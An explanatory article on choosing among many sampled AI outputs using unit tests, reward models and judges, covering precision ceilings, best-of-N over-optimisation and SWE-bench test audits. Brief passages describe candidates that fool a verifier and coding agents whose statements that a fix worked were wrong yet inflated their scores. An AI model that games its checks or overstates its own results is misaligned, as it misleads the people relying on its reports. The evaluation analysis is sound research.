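# Choosing among scored AI outputs: top score, thresholds, human review, majority vote and early stopping

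## Candidates, verifiers and the five selection rules

A language model chooses each word partly at random, so it usually gives different answers when asked the same question several times. Developers use this variation by having a model produce many complete answers to one task and a second process choose among them. This practice is called repeated sampling or resampling. It can make a weak model useful on tasks it seldom gets right on the first attempt, if the second process can pick out the successful attempts.

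A candidate is a complete output that could be chosen as the answer, and a verifier is whatever evaluates the candidates. For programs, the verifier is often a suite of unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Other verifiers include reward models (models trained to score answers), general-purpose language models prompted to act as judges, and formal proof checkers such as Lean, which check every step of a proof mechanically. Some verifiers return only a pass or fail verdict, while others return a score, which the system turns into a verdict by accepting every candidate at or above a threshold.

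One problem in HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. Suppose a model writes ten candidate programs and the system runs the problem's unit tests on each. The system then submits one of the programs that passed, or abstains if none did. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes a program for this problem that passed but was wrong. It converted decimal numbers to whole numbers, which the original tests missed because they contained only whole numbers. A larger set of tests that included decimals exposed the error.

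### Two conditions for success

A correct submission requires that a correct candidate exists and that the system selects it. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, writes this as a product:

P(success) = P(a correct candidate exists) × P(a correct one is selected, given that one exists)

The first factor is coverage. If a single candidate for the task is correct with probability p, the solve rate, and the N candidates are independent, then all of them are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N, and

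coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.10, ten candidates give 65% coverage and fifty give 99%. With p = 0.01, ten candidates give less than 10%, and it takes about 300 to reach 95%.

The formula applies to one task at a time, and using an average solve rate in it can greatly overstate coverage. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. Iyengar gets 61% by using each problem's own solve rate. The figure is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems, so extra attempts at those add very little.

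Researchers who report coverage on a benchmark usually call it pass@k, the share of tasks solved by at least one of k candidates. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, estimate it by drawing a larger number N of candidates per task, counting the C correct ones, and computing 1 − (N−C choose k)/(N choose k). The fraction is the chance that k candidates picked from the N without replacement are all wrong. If two of ten candidates are correct, pass@5 is 78%.

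Coverage is the success rate that a perfect verifier would give. It depends on the generating model and the number of attempts. The verifier's errors affect how far the actual success rate falls below coverage.

### Recall, false positive rate and precision

A candidate is correct or wrong, and the verifier accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. The table gives the number of each for 1,000 candidates with a solve rate of 0.10 and a verifier that accepts 90% of correct candidates and 5% of wrong ones.

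| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 90 (true positives) | 45 (false positives) | 135 |
| Rejected | 10 (false negatives) | 855 (true negatives) | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall, or the true positive rate (TPR), is the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts (first column, 90 of 100). The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts (second column, 45 of 900). Precision, which matters to anyone about to use an accepted candidate, is the share of accepted candidates that are correct (top row, 90 of 135, or 67%).

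To get precision for any solve rate, take one candidate at random. It is both correct and accepted with probability p·TPR, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)·FPR. The sum of the two is the verifier's acceptance rate, and precision is the first part of that sum divided by the whole:

precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

If the verifier stays the same but the task gets harder, so that p = 0.01, it takes 10,000 candidates to find 100 correct ones. The verifier still accepts 90 of those, but it also accepts 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones (5%). Precision drops to 90 out of 585, or 15%. On an easy task with p = 0.50, the same verifier would have a precision of 95%, so its acceptance deserves much more trust there than on the hard task.

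The odds that an accepted candidate is correct equal the odds before verification, p/(1 − p), multiplied by TPR/FPR. In the example TPR/FPR is 18, so the verifier turns odds of 1 to 9 into 2 to 1, and odds of 1 to 99 into 18 to 99. To reach 90% precision at p = 0.01, the ratio would have to be 891, which means a verifier with a recall of 0.9 could accept only about one in every thousand wrong candidates. Perfect recall would raise precision only from 15% to 17%, whereas halving the false positive rate would raise it to 27%. Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2025) make a related point in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*: a verifier with many candidates to choose from can miss some correct ones as long as its acceptances are reliable. If the false positive rate is zero, as it is in principle for a proof checker, precision is 100% at every solve rate above zero.

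*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measures the benefit of a verifier by its gain, which is precision minus solve rate. It uses precision because the success rate approaches that level when the system keeps sampling until the verifier accepts something. In the example, the gain is 57 percentage points at p = 0.10 and 14 at p = 0.01. If a person reads every accepted candidate, low precision adds reading time instead of wrong submissions. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) derives the number of readings per correct candidate found, which equals one divided by precision. That is 1.5 readings on the easier task (p = 0.10) and 6.5 on the harder one (p = 0.01).

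Medicine uses the same table with different terms: disease for correctness, prevalence for the solve rate, sensitivity for recall and positive predictive value for precision. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* presents the table this way for diagnostic tests in general. Physicians learn that a positive result is less likely to be correct when the disease is rare. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises treating sensitivity and specificity (one minus the false positive rate) as stable properties of a test and predictive value as dependent on prevalence, but adds that sensitivity and specificity can also shift in practice.

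That reservation matters a good deal for AI verifiers. Iyengar examined eight language-model judges on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and found that their recall and false positive rate both varied with question difficulty (rank correlations of 0.54 and 0.65). A verifier of software patches was more lenient on easy issues than on hard ones. The drop from 67% to 15% therefore assumes that both rates stay constant. The drop will be smaller for a verifier that becomes stricter about wrong candidates on hard tasks without rejecting correct ones in the same proportion, and larger for one that accepts wrong candidates more often on hard tasks. Only labelled candidates from tasks of the relevant difficulty can show which applies to a given verifier.

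Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor substitute for the two rates. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 judge GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and its verdicts were right 84% of the time. GPT-5.5 gets about 81% of the questions right, so a judge that accepted every answer would have scored almost as well. When correct candidates are rare, a useless verifier that rejects everything can score even better than a useful one. At p = 0.01 it is 99% accurate, while the verifier in the worked example is 95% accurate. Choi and colleagues look instead at recall minus false positive rate, which medical statisticians call the Youden index. It is zero for a verifier that accepts everything and for one that rejects everything.

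The acceptance rate also carries information about the solve rate. It is 13.5% in the example at p = 0.10 and 5.9% at p = 0.01, where it has sunk close to the false positive rate and most acceptances must be mistakes. Solving for p gives

p = (acceptance rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR),

which lets an operator estimate the solve rate on new tasks without labelling the new candidates. The estimate assumes that the two rates, measured on candidates that people have checked, still apply, and it becomes very noisy when they lie close together.

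Some of these terms are used differently in the literature. Brown and colleagues use "precision" for how often a system can identify the correct samples in its collection, which is closer to the second factor of success than to the share of accepted candidates that are correct. When Stroebl and colleagues compare how often weak and strong models produce false positives, they report the share of passing programs that are wrong. This is one minus precision, not the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong programs that pass.

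### Ranking and calibration

Ranking and calibration are separate qualities of a numerical score. A score ranks well if correct candidates tend to score above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly drawn correct candidate outscores a randomly drawn wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A score is calibrated if it can be read as a probability, so that 80% of candidates scored 0.8 are correct. Expected calibration error measures how far a verifier is from this by grouping candidates with similar scores and averaging the gap between each group's mean score and the share of its candidates that are correct.

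A verifier can rank candidates well without being calibrated, and vice versa. Squaring calibrated scores keeps their order but turns 0.8 into 0.64, so they are no longer calibrated. A verifier that gave 0.10 to every candidate from a model with a 10% solve rate would be perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing between them.

Good results from picking the top candidate are weak evidence that a verifier's scores will support a threshold. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two reward models for software repair. Submitting the top-scored attempt raised the share of issues solved by 4.7 points with one model and 4.5 with the other, but their AUCs differed by 0.095 and the first was three times better calibrated. The first model's scores for successful and failed attempts were far enough apart to allow a reliable threshold, while the second model's scores overlapped.

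Models' own statements of confidence tend to be informative but badly calibrated. Choi and colleagues found that more confident answers were generally more often correct, yet all eight models they ran on MMMU-Pro, a test with images, were overconfident on average, by 10 percentage points in the best case and almost 60 in the worst. However, *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for systems that detect invented citations, reports that the confidence of two open-weight models was effectively uninformative for deciding which of their flags to check first.

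A verifier's measured accuracy also depends on whether it is comparing attempts at the same task. In software-repair data that Iyengar analysed, a verifier's AUC was 0.79 over all attempts pooled together and 0.75 among attempts at the same issue. Part of the pooled figure came from recognising easy issues, which doesn't help choose between two patches for one issue. A threshold that suits one generating model may also not suit another. For 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model passed a fixed threshold more often than wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter version. The difference disappeared when Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed.

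### The five rules

Top-1 selection submits the candidate with the highest score, however low that score is. It is commonly called best-of-N, the name used in the documentation of Scorio, a software library for combining sampled answers. The scores must rank candidates well within a task, especially at the top, because one wrong candidate with an inflated score can displace every correct one. They need to be calibrated only if the operator also wants to abstain when even the best candidate is probably wrong.

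Threshold triage sets in advance what happens to candidates at each score level. The system automatically submits candidates above an upper threshold and rejects those below a lower one, and a person reviews those in the band between. With a pass-or-fail verifier, there is a single cutoff, and the system submits a candidate that passes or abstains if none does. The rule needs calibrated scores, or at least recall and false positive rates measured at each threshold for the tasks at hand. The right thresholds depend on how serious each kind of error is.

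In top-k human review, people read the k highest-scoring candidates and make the final decision, with k set by the time they have. The verifier has to rank well over the whole pool, which may mix many tasks, and place most of the correct candidates in the top k, because nobody will see the others. Calibration matters little as long as k is fixed.

Majority vote groups the candidates by final answer and submits the most common one. It uses no verifier, but a program must be able to tell whether two answers are equal, as it can with numbers or multiple-choice letters. For the vote to succeed, the correct answer must be more common than any single wrong answer, which can happen with well under half of the votes if the wrong answers differ from one another. Some variants use a verifier to weight the votes or to drop low-scoring candidates before the count.

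Early stopping ends generation before the budget runs out, and it works alongside a rule that picks the answer. The system may stop at the first accepted candidate, which requires a verifier precise enough that its first acceptance is worth submitting. It may instead stop once the leading answer in a vote is unlikely to lose its lead, which requires no verifier. It may also cut off a single candidate midway when the model's running confidence falls too low, but this works only if the confidence signal separates good candidates from bad before they are complete.

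## Submitting the first program that passes its tests

The simplest way to use repeated sampling for code is to have a model write a program, run the available unit tests on it, and try again if it fails. The system submits the first program that passes, or abstains if none passes after N attempts. The method needs only a pass or fail result, and running tests takes little compute, so people hoped that a small model with many attempts could match a large one. In 2024 Stroebl and colleagues argued that the small model often can't, however many attempts it gets, because some wrong programs pass the tests.

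### The success formula and the precision ceiling

Iyengar gives an exact formula for how often this rule succeeds on a task. Let a be the probability that one attempt is correct and passes, and s the probability that it passes at all:

a = p·TPR

s = a + (1 − p)·FPR

The system submits a correct program on attempt k if the tests reject the first k − 1 programs, which has probability (1 − s)^(k−1), and the next program is correct and passes, which has probability a. Adding this up over N attempts gives a geometric series:

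S_N = a + a(1 − s) + … + a(1 − s)^(N−1) = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N)

The factor in the right-hand brackets is the probability that at least one program passes. It approaches 1 as N grows, so the probability of success approaches a/s, the verifier's precision on that task. This limit is the precision ceiling. The formula also applies to a system that generates all N programs and picks at random among those that pass, because this is equivalent to shuffling the programs and taking the first one that passes.

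If 10% of the programs generated for a task are correct (p = 0.10), and 90% of correct programs and 5% of incorrect ones pass the tests, then 9% of all programs are correct and pass (a = 0.09), and 13.5% pass in total (s = 0.135).

| Attempts | Correct submission | Wrong submission | Nothing submitted | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0% | 4.5% | 86.5% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 34.4% | 17.2% | 48.4% | 41.0% |
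| 10 | 51.0% | 25.5% | 23.5% | 65.1% |
| 20 | 63.0% | 31.5% | 5.5% | 87.8% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 33.3% | 0.1% | 99.5% |

After 50 attempts the model has almost certainly written a correct program, but the system submits a wrong one a third of the time. Allowing more attempts doesn't help, because by then some program has nearly always passed and the system has stopped. The formula assumes that attempts at the same task are independent, so it may be inaccurate for a model that keeps writing almost the same program.

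### The HumanEval and MBPP experiments

To measure how often passing programs are wrong, Stroebl and colleagues used two sets of tests for each problem, an ordinary set as the verifier and a much stricter set as a proxy for correctness. The ordinary tests came from HumanEval and MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises, and the stricter ones from their extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. They excluded problems whose extended tests were unreliable. For each model, they used at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem. The models included early ones such as CodeGen and Vicuna-7B, as well as Llama 3.1, Cohere's Command family and GPT-4o.

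The less accurate a model was on its first attempt, the larger the share of its passing programs that failed the extended tests, and the relationship was nearly linear across model families. A weak model therefore cannot catch up with a strong one by retrying if the strong model's single-attempt accuracy exceeds the weak model's precision ceiling. For example, a model with the 67% ceiling in the table above would never match one that gets 70% right on the first attempt. Several models in the experiment were in this position relative to GPT-4o.

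Poor tests for some of the problems caused much of the effect. The ordinary tests had a precision below 90% on 70 of 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of 321 MBPP problems. The gap between weak and strong models was wider on those problems than on the full benchmarks.

Iyengar reanalysed these programs in 2026 and found what looks like the opposite. Wrong programs from stronger models passed the ordinary tests more often: 1.5% of them passed for Vicuna-7B and 31% for GPT-4o. This false positive rate rose with single-attempt accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.97 across 17 models on HumanEval+ and 0.95 across ten models on MBPP+. The ordering was the same for three models on CodeContests, a set of competition problems for which Iyengar ran 80,403 programs against both the public tests and the full test set.

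The two findings are compatible because Stroebl and colleagues measured one minus precision, not the false positive rate. A strong model writes few wrong programs, but those are probably closer to correct and harder for a limited set of tests to catch. Suppose the weak model solves 10% of tasks and the strong one 90%, and every correct program passes. With false positive rates of 1.5% and 31%, their precisions are 88% and 97%, so the strong model's passing programs are still more likely to be correct, even though its wrong programs pass about twenty times as often.

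This matters when an operator replaces one model with another. In the illustration, an operator who switched to the stronger model but still used the old false positive rate would expect about one submission in 600 to be wrong, when the real figure is one in 30. With a scored verifier, the operator could reset the threshold for the new model. A fixed suite of pass-or-fail tests has no threshold, so the only remedies are to measure the rate again and to write better tests.

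### Why the best number of attempts is finite

In the table above, every extra attempt raises the chance of a correct submission. But a hidden bug in working software can do more harm than a missing feature, so the price of computing is not the only reason to stop. Suppose a correct submission is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −c, and abstaining is worth 0. A submission that is correct with probability q has expected value q − c(1 − q), which is positive only if q is greater than c/(1 + c). The required precision is 50% if a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, and 80% if it does four times as much.

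On a single task, the precision of a passing program is the same on the hundredth attempt as on the first. An operator with free computing should therefore either keep going until a program passes or not start at all. With a precision of 67%, these two choices are equally good at c = 2. The best limit on attempts, N, is finite and above zero only when tasks differ in difficulty and the operator can't tell them apart beforehand.

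Stroebl and colleagues give realistic numbers for such a mixture, taken from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. About 58% of the problems were easy for the model, with an average solve rate of 0.87, and the other 42% were hard, with a solve rate of 0.13. The tests accepted every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones, so precision is 96% on an easy task and 37% on a hard one. The next table shows the results for 1,000 tasks over the first four attempts.

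| Attempt | Easy tasks still open | Hard tasks still open | Correct programs submitted | Wrong programs submitted | Precision on this attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 580 | 420 | 559 | 110 | 84% |
| 2 | 57 | 274 | 85 | 61 | 58% |
| 3 | 6 | 179 | 28 | 39 | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 117 | 16 | 25 | 38% |

Nine in ten easy tasks leave the pool after one attempt, so the programs that pass later come mostly from hard tasks. This lowers precision even though the tests and the model stay the same. With c = 1, the best limit is two attempts, since a third would add more wrong programs than correct ones. With c = 4, the best limit is one attempt, and with c = 10, the system should submit nothing, because precision is below the required 91% even on the first attempt.

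An operator who could recognise hard tasks in advance would do better than any fixed limit on attempts. At c = 1 they would skip those tasks and retry the easy ones as long as necessary. A cap on attempts roughly approximates this strategy because repeated failure is evidence that a task is hard.

The example also shows how an operator can overestimate the ceiling. Of the programs that pass on the first attempt, 84% are correct, but with unlimited attempts only 72% of tasks end in a correct submission. The first figure is higher because easy tasks supply most of the programs that pass on the first attempt. With unlimited attempts, every task eventually gets one submission, so the ceiling is the average of the tasks' precisions, and hard tasks count as much as easy ones.

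Stroebl and colleagues used the actual HumanEval data to compute the average reward for every limit up to 200 attempts, setting c to 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 and shuffling the order of the programs 1,000 times. The best limit was often below ten. At c = 4 it was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown. When the penalty c was low, some models benefited from many more attempts because their share of wrong submissions rose only slowly. These included the Code Llama and Command families but not Llama 3.1 70B, and Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference. They also had no data on the value of c in real deployments. The finding that the best limit is often below ten therefore applies to these models, tests and assumed values of c, and an operator with other tests has to work out the limit again.

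*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) later measured the same decline in mathematical reasoning. It sorted problems by how many attempts it took for the verifier to accept at least one answer and reject at least one. Human experts then rechecked a random sample of the accepted answers and judged 28% of them wrong for problems that took two attempts, 35% for three or four, and 49% for five to eight.

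Rao and colleagues also prove that this pattern should occur if the false positive rate is constant, all correct answers pass, and nothing is known beforehand about a problem's solve rate. Under these assumptions, each failure before the first accepted answer raises the expected chance that this answer is wrong. The increase from group to group matters more than the measured percentages, which probably overstate the verifier's overall error because the groups exclude problems on which all the model's answers passed.

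When language models did the same rechecking, their estimates also rose but were far too low. One model's estimates were 12%, 18% and 24%, and another's were 7%, 10% and 13%. An operator who used either model to estimate precision would allow too many attempts.

### Tests that reject correct programs

The ordinary tests in the HumanEval experiments erred only by accepting incorrect programs, because Stroebl and colleagues left out the problems on which those tests rejected programs that the extended tests accepted. They considered wrong rejections less serious in general, since the model can try again until a correct program passes. They noted that a verifier might reject every correct solution to a task, but said it was unclear whether this happens in practice. Two audits that OpenAI published in 2026 suggest that something close to this does happen.

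The audits concern SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, benchmarks in which a model must change the code of a real software project. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of an issue and the code from before the fix, and the benchmark runs hidden tests taken from the developers' fix. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, while others check that the rest of the software still works. A benchmark uses such tests to grade a single submission, but a system that retried until they passed would be affected by all of their errors.

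OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests enforced implementation details that the problem description didn't require, and in 18.8% they checked for features that weren't in the description. For example, one problem is to make the pyreverse tool read Python type hints. Its tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the description, so a working patch that gives the function a different name fails before the tests start.

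More attempts help little on such a problem. Its recall is close to zero, so a is too, and almost every correct patch will fail for the same reason as the last one. An average recall of 0.9 can therefore describe two different test suites. If every task's tests have a 10% chance of rejecting each correct program, retrying recovers nearly all of the loss. If the tests for one task in ten reject all correct programs and the other tests reject none, retrying recovers none of the loss on those tasks, and any program that passes there is wrong. With the solve rate and false positive rate from the worked example, the ceiling would be 62% in the second case instead of 67%.

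A model can still pass an over-specific test if it has memorized the required detail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. Such tests select for memory of the original fix, and a model working on new software won't have one to recall.

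The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited problems that its model often failed. The 82 or so faulty problems make up about 16% of the 500, which is already more than the 5–10% that Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated. Choosing problems this way also meant that the audit could find tests that were too strict but would miss those so lenient that models passed them.

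The second audit did look for lenient tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks based on their instructions, tests and model attempts. AI agents then investigated these tasks under a researcher's supervision, and five software engineers separately reviewed each one. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after the agent-assisted review classed 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken and the engineers classed 249 (34.1%) as broken.

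Over-strict tests were again among the main faults, but some suites checked so little that incomplete fixes could pass. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks and the agent-assisted review in 4.1%, the largest difference between the two. Weak tests may be harder to notice than strict ones because they cause no visible failures. Both percentages count tasks with weak tests, so they are not false positive rates. The share of wrong programs that pass could be very high on those tasks and close to zero on the rest.

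### Maintainers' judgments of passing patches

Even a good test suite covers only part of what people want from a program. Stroebl and colleagues asked models to follow simple style instructions, such as a naming convention or a maximum line length. Programs that passed the ordinary tests but failed the extended ones followed these instructions less often. This was true for every model and all four measures the researchers tried.

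A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to merge into the code, are the people best placed to judge a patch. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) tested how closely their decisions match SWE-bench Verified results. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, asked four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 patches by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, as The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* describes. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

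Maintainers don't always agree about human patches either, so METR adjusted for the noise in their decisions using a baseline of patches written by people, according to daily.dev's summary, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*. The summary puts the average gap between the test score and the maintainers' merge rate at 24 percentage points. The software publication LeadDev reports that the rejected share ranged from half to two-thirds, depending on the model.

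Some patches were rejected for poor code quality, which a strict definition of correctness would ignore. But The Decoder reports that many had basic functional errors and failed to fix the underlying problem, and others broke unrelated code. The precision of the SWE-bench tests was therefore about one half if "correct" means fit to merge, and somewhat higher if it means only that the patch works. METR does not treat the result as a limit on what the models can do, because the agents had no chance to revise their patches after criticism, as a human contributor would. However, this lack of revision is realistic for an operator who submits the first passing patch without further review. The study predates the current generation of models.

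Merging doesn't prove that a change is correct either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines changes by coding agents that were meant to make software faster. Of 30 merged changes, 18 delivered the intended improvement on the main workload, while nine brought no significant gain or made things slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code, so passing them is no evidence of a speed-up. Running new tests on the old code first would expose this problem with almost no extra work, and SWE-bench requires some of its tests to fail on the old code.

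### Raising the ceiling

These results all depend on the particular tests used, which developers can improve. In the worked example, cutting the false positive rate from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the ceiling from 67% to 91%. Iyengar found that the public tests on CodeContests accepted no wrong programs on most problems but many on a few. Where tests accept no wrong programs, extra attempts can only help, so the weak suites are the place to start.

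Adding a different kind of check has a similar effect. Suppose a language model reviews each program that passes the tests and approves 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. If its errors are independent of the tests' errors, the combined recall is 0.81 and the combined false positive rate is 0.01. The ceiling becomes 90%. After ten attempts, the system submits a correct program 55% of the time instead of 51%, and a wrong one 6% of the time instead of 26%. Real checks often fail on the same programs, so the improvement will usually be smaller.

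*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes a repair system that works this way. Once the failing test passes, a language model trained as a judge decides whether the patch is reasonably good, and an automated system then builds and tests other parts of the software the patch might affect. These checks only determine which patches are sent to the team that owns the test, which reads each one along with the results and a record of how the agent arrived at it.

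The ceiling also matters less when the budget is small. Iyengar compares the real verifier with an ideal one that has the same recall but never accepts a wrong program. Their success rates differ by at most N·(1 − p)·FPR, because the results can differ only if the real verifier accepts at least one wrong program. The actual difference is usually much smaller. In the worked example, the ideal verifier succeeds 17.2% of the time with two attempts and the real one 16.8%. The figures are 37.6% and 34.4% with five attempts, 61% and 51% with ten, and 99% and 67% with fifty. Someone who has the budget for only a few attempts on hard tasks loses little to false positives and would gain more from a better model.

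That comparison counts only successes, so a wrong submission is scored the same as no submission. In the example, a third of the submissions are wrong however small the budget. The argument from small budgets therefore works for a benchmark score, or for an operator whose staff will read the program anyway, but not for an operator who intends to deploy the program unread.

With few attempts, wrong rejections can also be the larger problem. In Iyengar's data on SWE-bench Verified, a language model rated the patches. With one attempt per issue, submitting only patches rated 0.5 or higher reduced the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the threshold excluded correct patches and there was no second attempt to replace them. Iyengar's planner, a program that picks settings from a small labelled sample, chose no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter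 one for four or more. From two attempts onward, however, submitting the highest-rated patch resolved more issues than any of the thresholds.

It is less clear how well the rule works when nobody has written tests beforehand, as is usual with new software. The model then has to write both the tests and the program. If it misunderstands the task, both may contain the same mistake, and the program will pass. Stroebl and colleagues used only tests written by people. They expected that model-written tests might widen the gap between weak and strong models and would also reject some correct programs, but they did not check either prediction.

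## Submitting the candidate with the highest score

A numerical score can distinguish between two candidates that would both pass a test. The simplest way to use it is to submit the highest-scored of the N candidates. This often works well when N is small. When N is large, adding candidates can lower the success rate on a task, whereas under the pass-or-fail rule the success rate only rises towards the precision ceiling.

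### A verifier for school mathematics

An early and influential example is OpenAI's *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021), which introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. A mistake in any step usually makes the final answer wrong, and the language models of the time made mistakes often. A simple extrapolation suggested that a model would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of the problems in one attempt, while the largest model in the experiments had 175 billion. Cobbe and colleagues therefore trained a second model to choose among many attempts.

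They first trained a generator on the 7,500 training problems, with only two passes through the data. Longer training made its solutions too similar, which reduced the chance that at least one of 100 would be right. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program labelled each solution by comparing its final answer with the known one. Solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning were therefore labelled correct, so the labels contained some false positives. The verifier learned from these labels to predict the probability that a solution is correct.

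On each test problem, the system generated 100 solutions and submitted the one its verifier scored highest. A 6-billion-parameter generator with a verifier of the same size did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once, so the verifier was worth about a thirtyfold increase in model size. The verifier did not help when the training set was small, probably because it memorised the answers to the training problems instead of learning what good reasoning looks like. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues took this as a sign that the verifier often relied on rough cues rather than checking solutions thoroughly.

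They then varied the number of solutions that the 6-billion-parameter verifier ranked. Accuracy rose up to 400 solutions per problem and fell beyond that. They attributed the drop to a wider search eventually finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". Such solutions arise by chance, because a verifier that relies on rough cues will overrate a few wrong solutions, and a larger sample is more likely to contain one. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Choosing the highest score favours correct candidates, but also candidates whose scores are too high by mistake. One remedy is to let several of the top solutions vote on the answer, so that a single inflated score can't decide it. With 100 solutions, it worked best to let the top three to five vote, and with 3,200, about the top 30.

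### Trained verifiers for software repair

Later researchers applied the same idea to software agents, which explore and edit a project's code to produce a patch. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter agent and ran it 26 times on each problem in SWE-bench Verified. Their scorer was a 14-billion-parameter model that read the issue, the patch and the record of the agent's work, then predicted "yes" or "no" for whether the attempt was correct. The score was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They compared this with a second scorer, which used a model to write new tests for each issue. It discarded the patches that did worst on the project's existing tests, then ranked the rest by how many of the new tests they passed.

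| Patch submitted | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| A single attempt | 34.4% |
| Highest score, scorer reads only the patch | 37.6% |
| Highest score, scorer reads the patch and the agent's record | 42.8% |
| Most generated tests passed | 43.7% |
| Scorer and tests combined | 51.0% |
| Any correct patch among the 26 (coverage) | 64.4% |

The scorer alone recovered 28% of the difference between a single attempt and coverage, and the combination recovered 55%. Both verifiers plateaued at around 43% when used separately, for different reasons. For most issues, fewer than a fifth of the generated tests distinguished the best correct patches from the best incorrect ones, which left many ties. A few tests passed wrong patches and failed correct ones.

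The scorer rarely produced ties, but it relied too heavily on the agent's descriptions of its own work. When Jain and colleagues examined which text most influenced a "yes" for one incorrect patch, they found the agent's statements that it had reproduced the issue and that the fix worked. The drop to 37.6% without the agent's record shows that this text is informative on average. But the agent's statements can be wrong in the same way as its patch, so a confidently mistaken agent may receive a high score.

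The combined method keeps only the patches that the scorer ranks highest, orders them by tests passed, and uses the score to break ties. It works because a wrong patch has to pass two verifiers with different weaknesses. Adding tests also helped more than adding patches. Five additional patches per issue raised the result from 47.6% to 48.4%, while five additional runs of the cheaper test-writing model raised it to 49.3%.

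A newer verifier does better without running any code. *SWE-World* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that predicts a structured test report for each patch before giving a verdict. With eight attempts per issue, selecting by its score raised the share of resolved issues from 55.0% to 68.2%. On the same attempts, the R2E-Gym scorer reached 59.4% and a scorer from the OpenHands project 59.6%. The new verifier came much closer to coverage than these older scorers, though they may have been at a disadvantage because their developers built them for other agents' attempts. The new verifier's results also improved with every increase from one attempt to eight.

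All of these experiments used far fewer than the 400 candidates at which accuracy peaked on GSM8K. Iyengar found no public collection with more than about 25 labelled attempts per SWE-bench issue by the same agent, and estimates that reaching 64 attempts per issue would take about 32,000 agent runs. Whether scorers for software patches also fail in very large pools therefore remains untested.

### What happens as the number of candidates grows

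Iyengar derives a formula that explains both the rise and the fall. Divide the score range into bins, ordered from lowest to highest, and define the following quantities for one task:

- r_c[b] is the probability that a random candidate is correct and has a score in bin b.
- r_w[b] is the probability that a random candidate is wrong and has a score in bin b.
- r[b] = r_c[b] + r_w[b] is the probability that a random candidate falls in bin b at all.
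- R_b is the probability that it falls in bin b or any lower bin. R_{b−1} is the same for the bins below b, and is zero when b is the lowest bin.

If the N candidates are independent and the system picks at random within the highest bin that contains any, the probability of submitting a correct one is

P_N = Σ_b (R_b^N − R_{b−1}^N) · r_c[b]/r[b]

All N candidates fall in bin b or lower with probability R_b^N, and all fall below bin b with probability R_{b−1}^N. The difference is the probability that b is the highest occupied bin. A candidate from that bin is correct with probability r_c[b]/r[b], the bin's precision. The formula multiplies each bin's precision by the probability that the bin is the highest occupied, then adds up the results over all bins.

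Under the top-score rule, the highest bin becomes almost certain to contain a candidate as N grows. P_N therefore approaches the precision of that bin alone, and most accepted candidates, which score lower, stop affecting the result. Under the pass-or-fail rule, the limit is the average precision of everything the verifier accepts.

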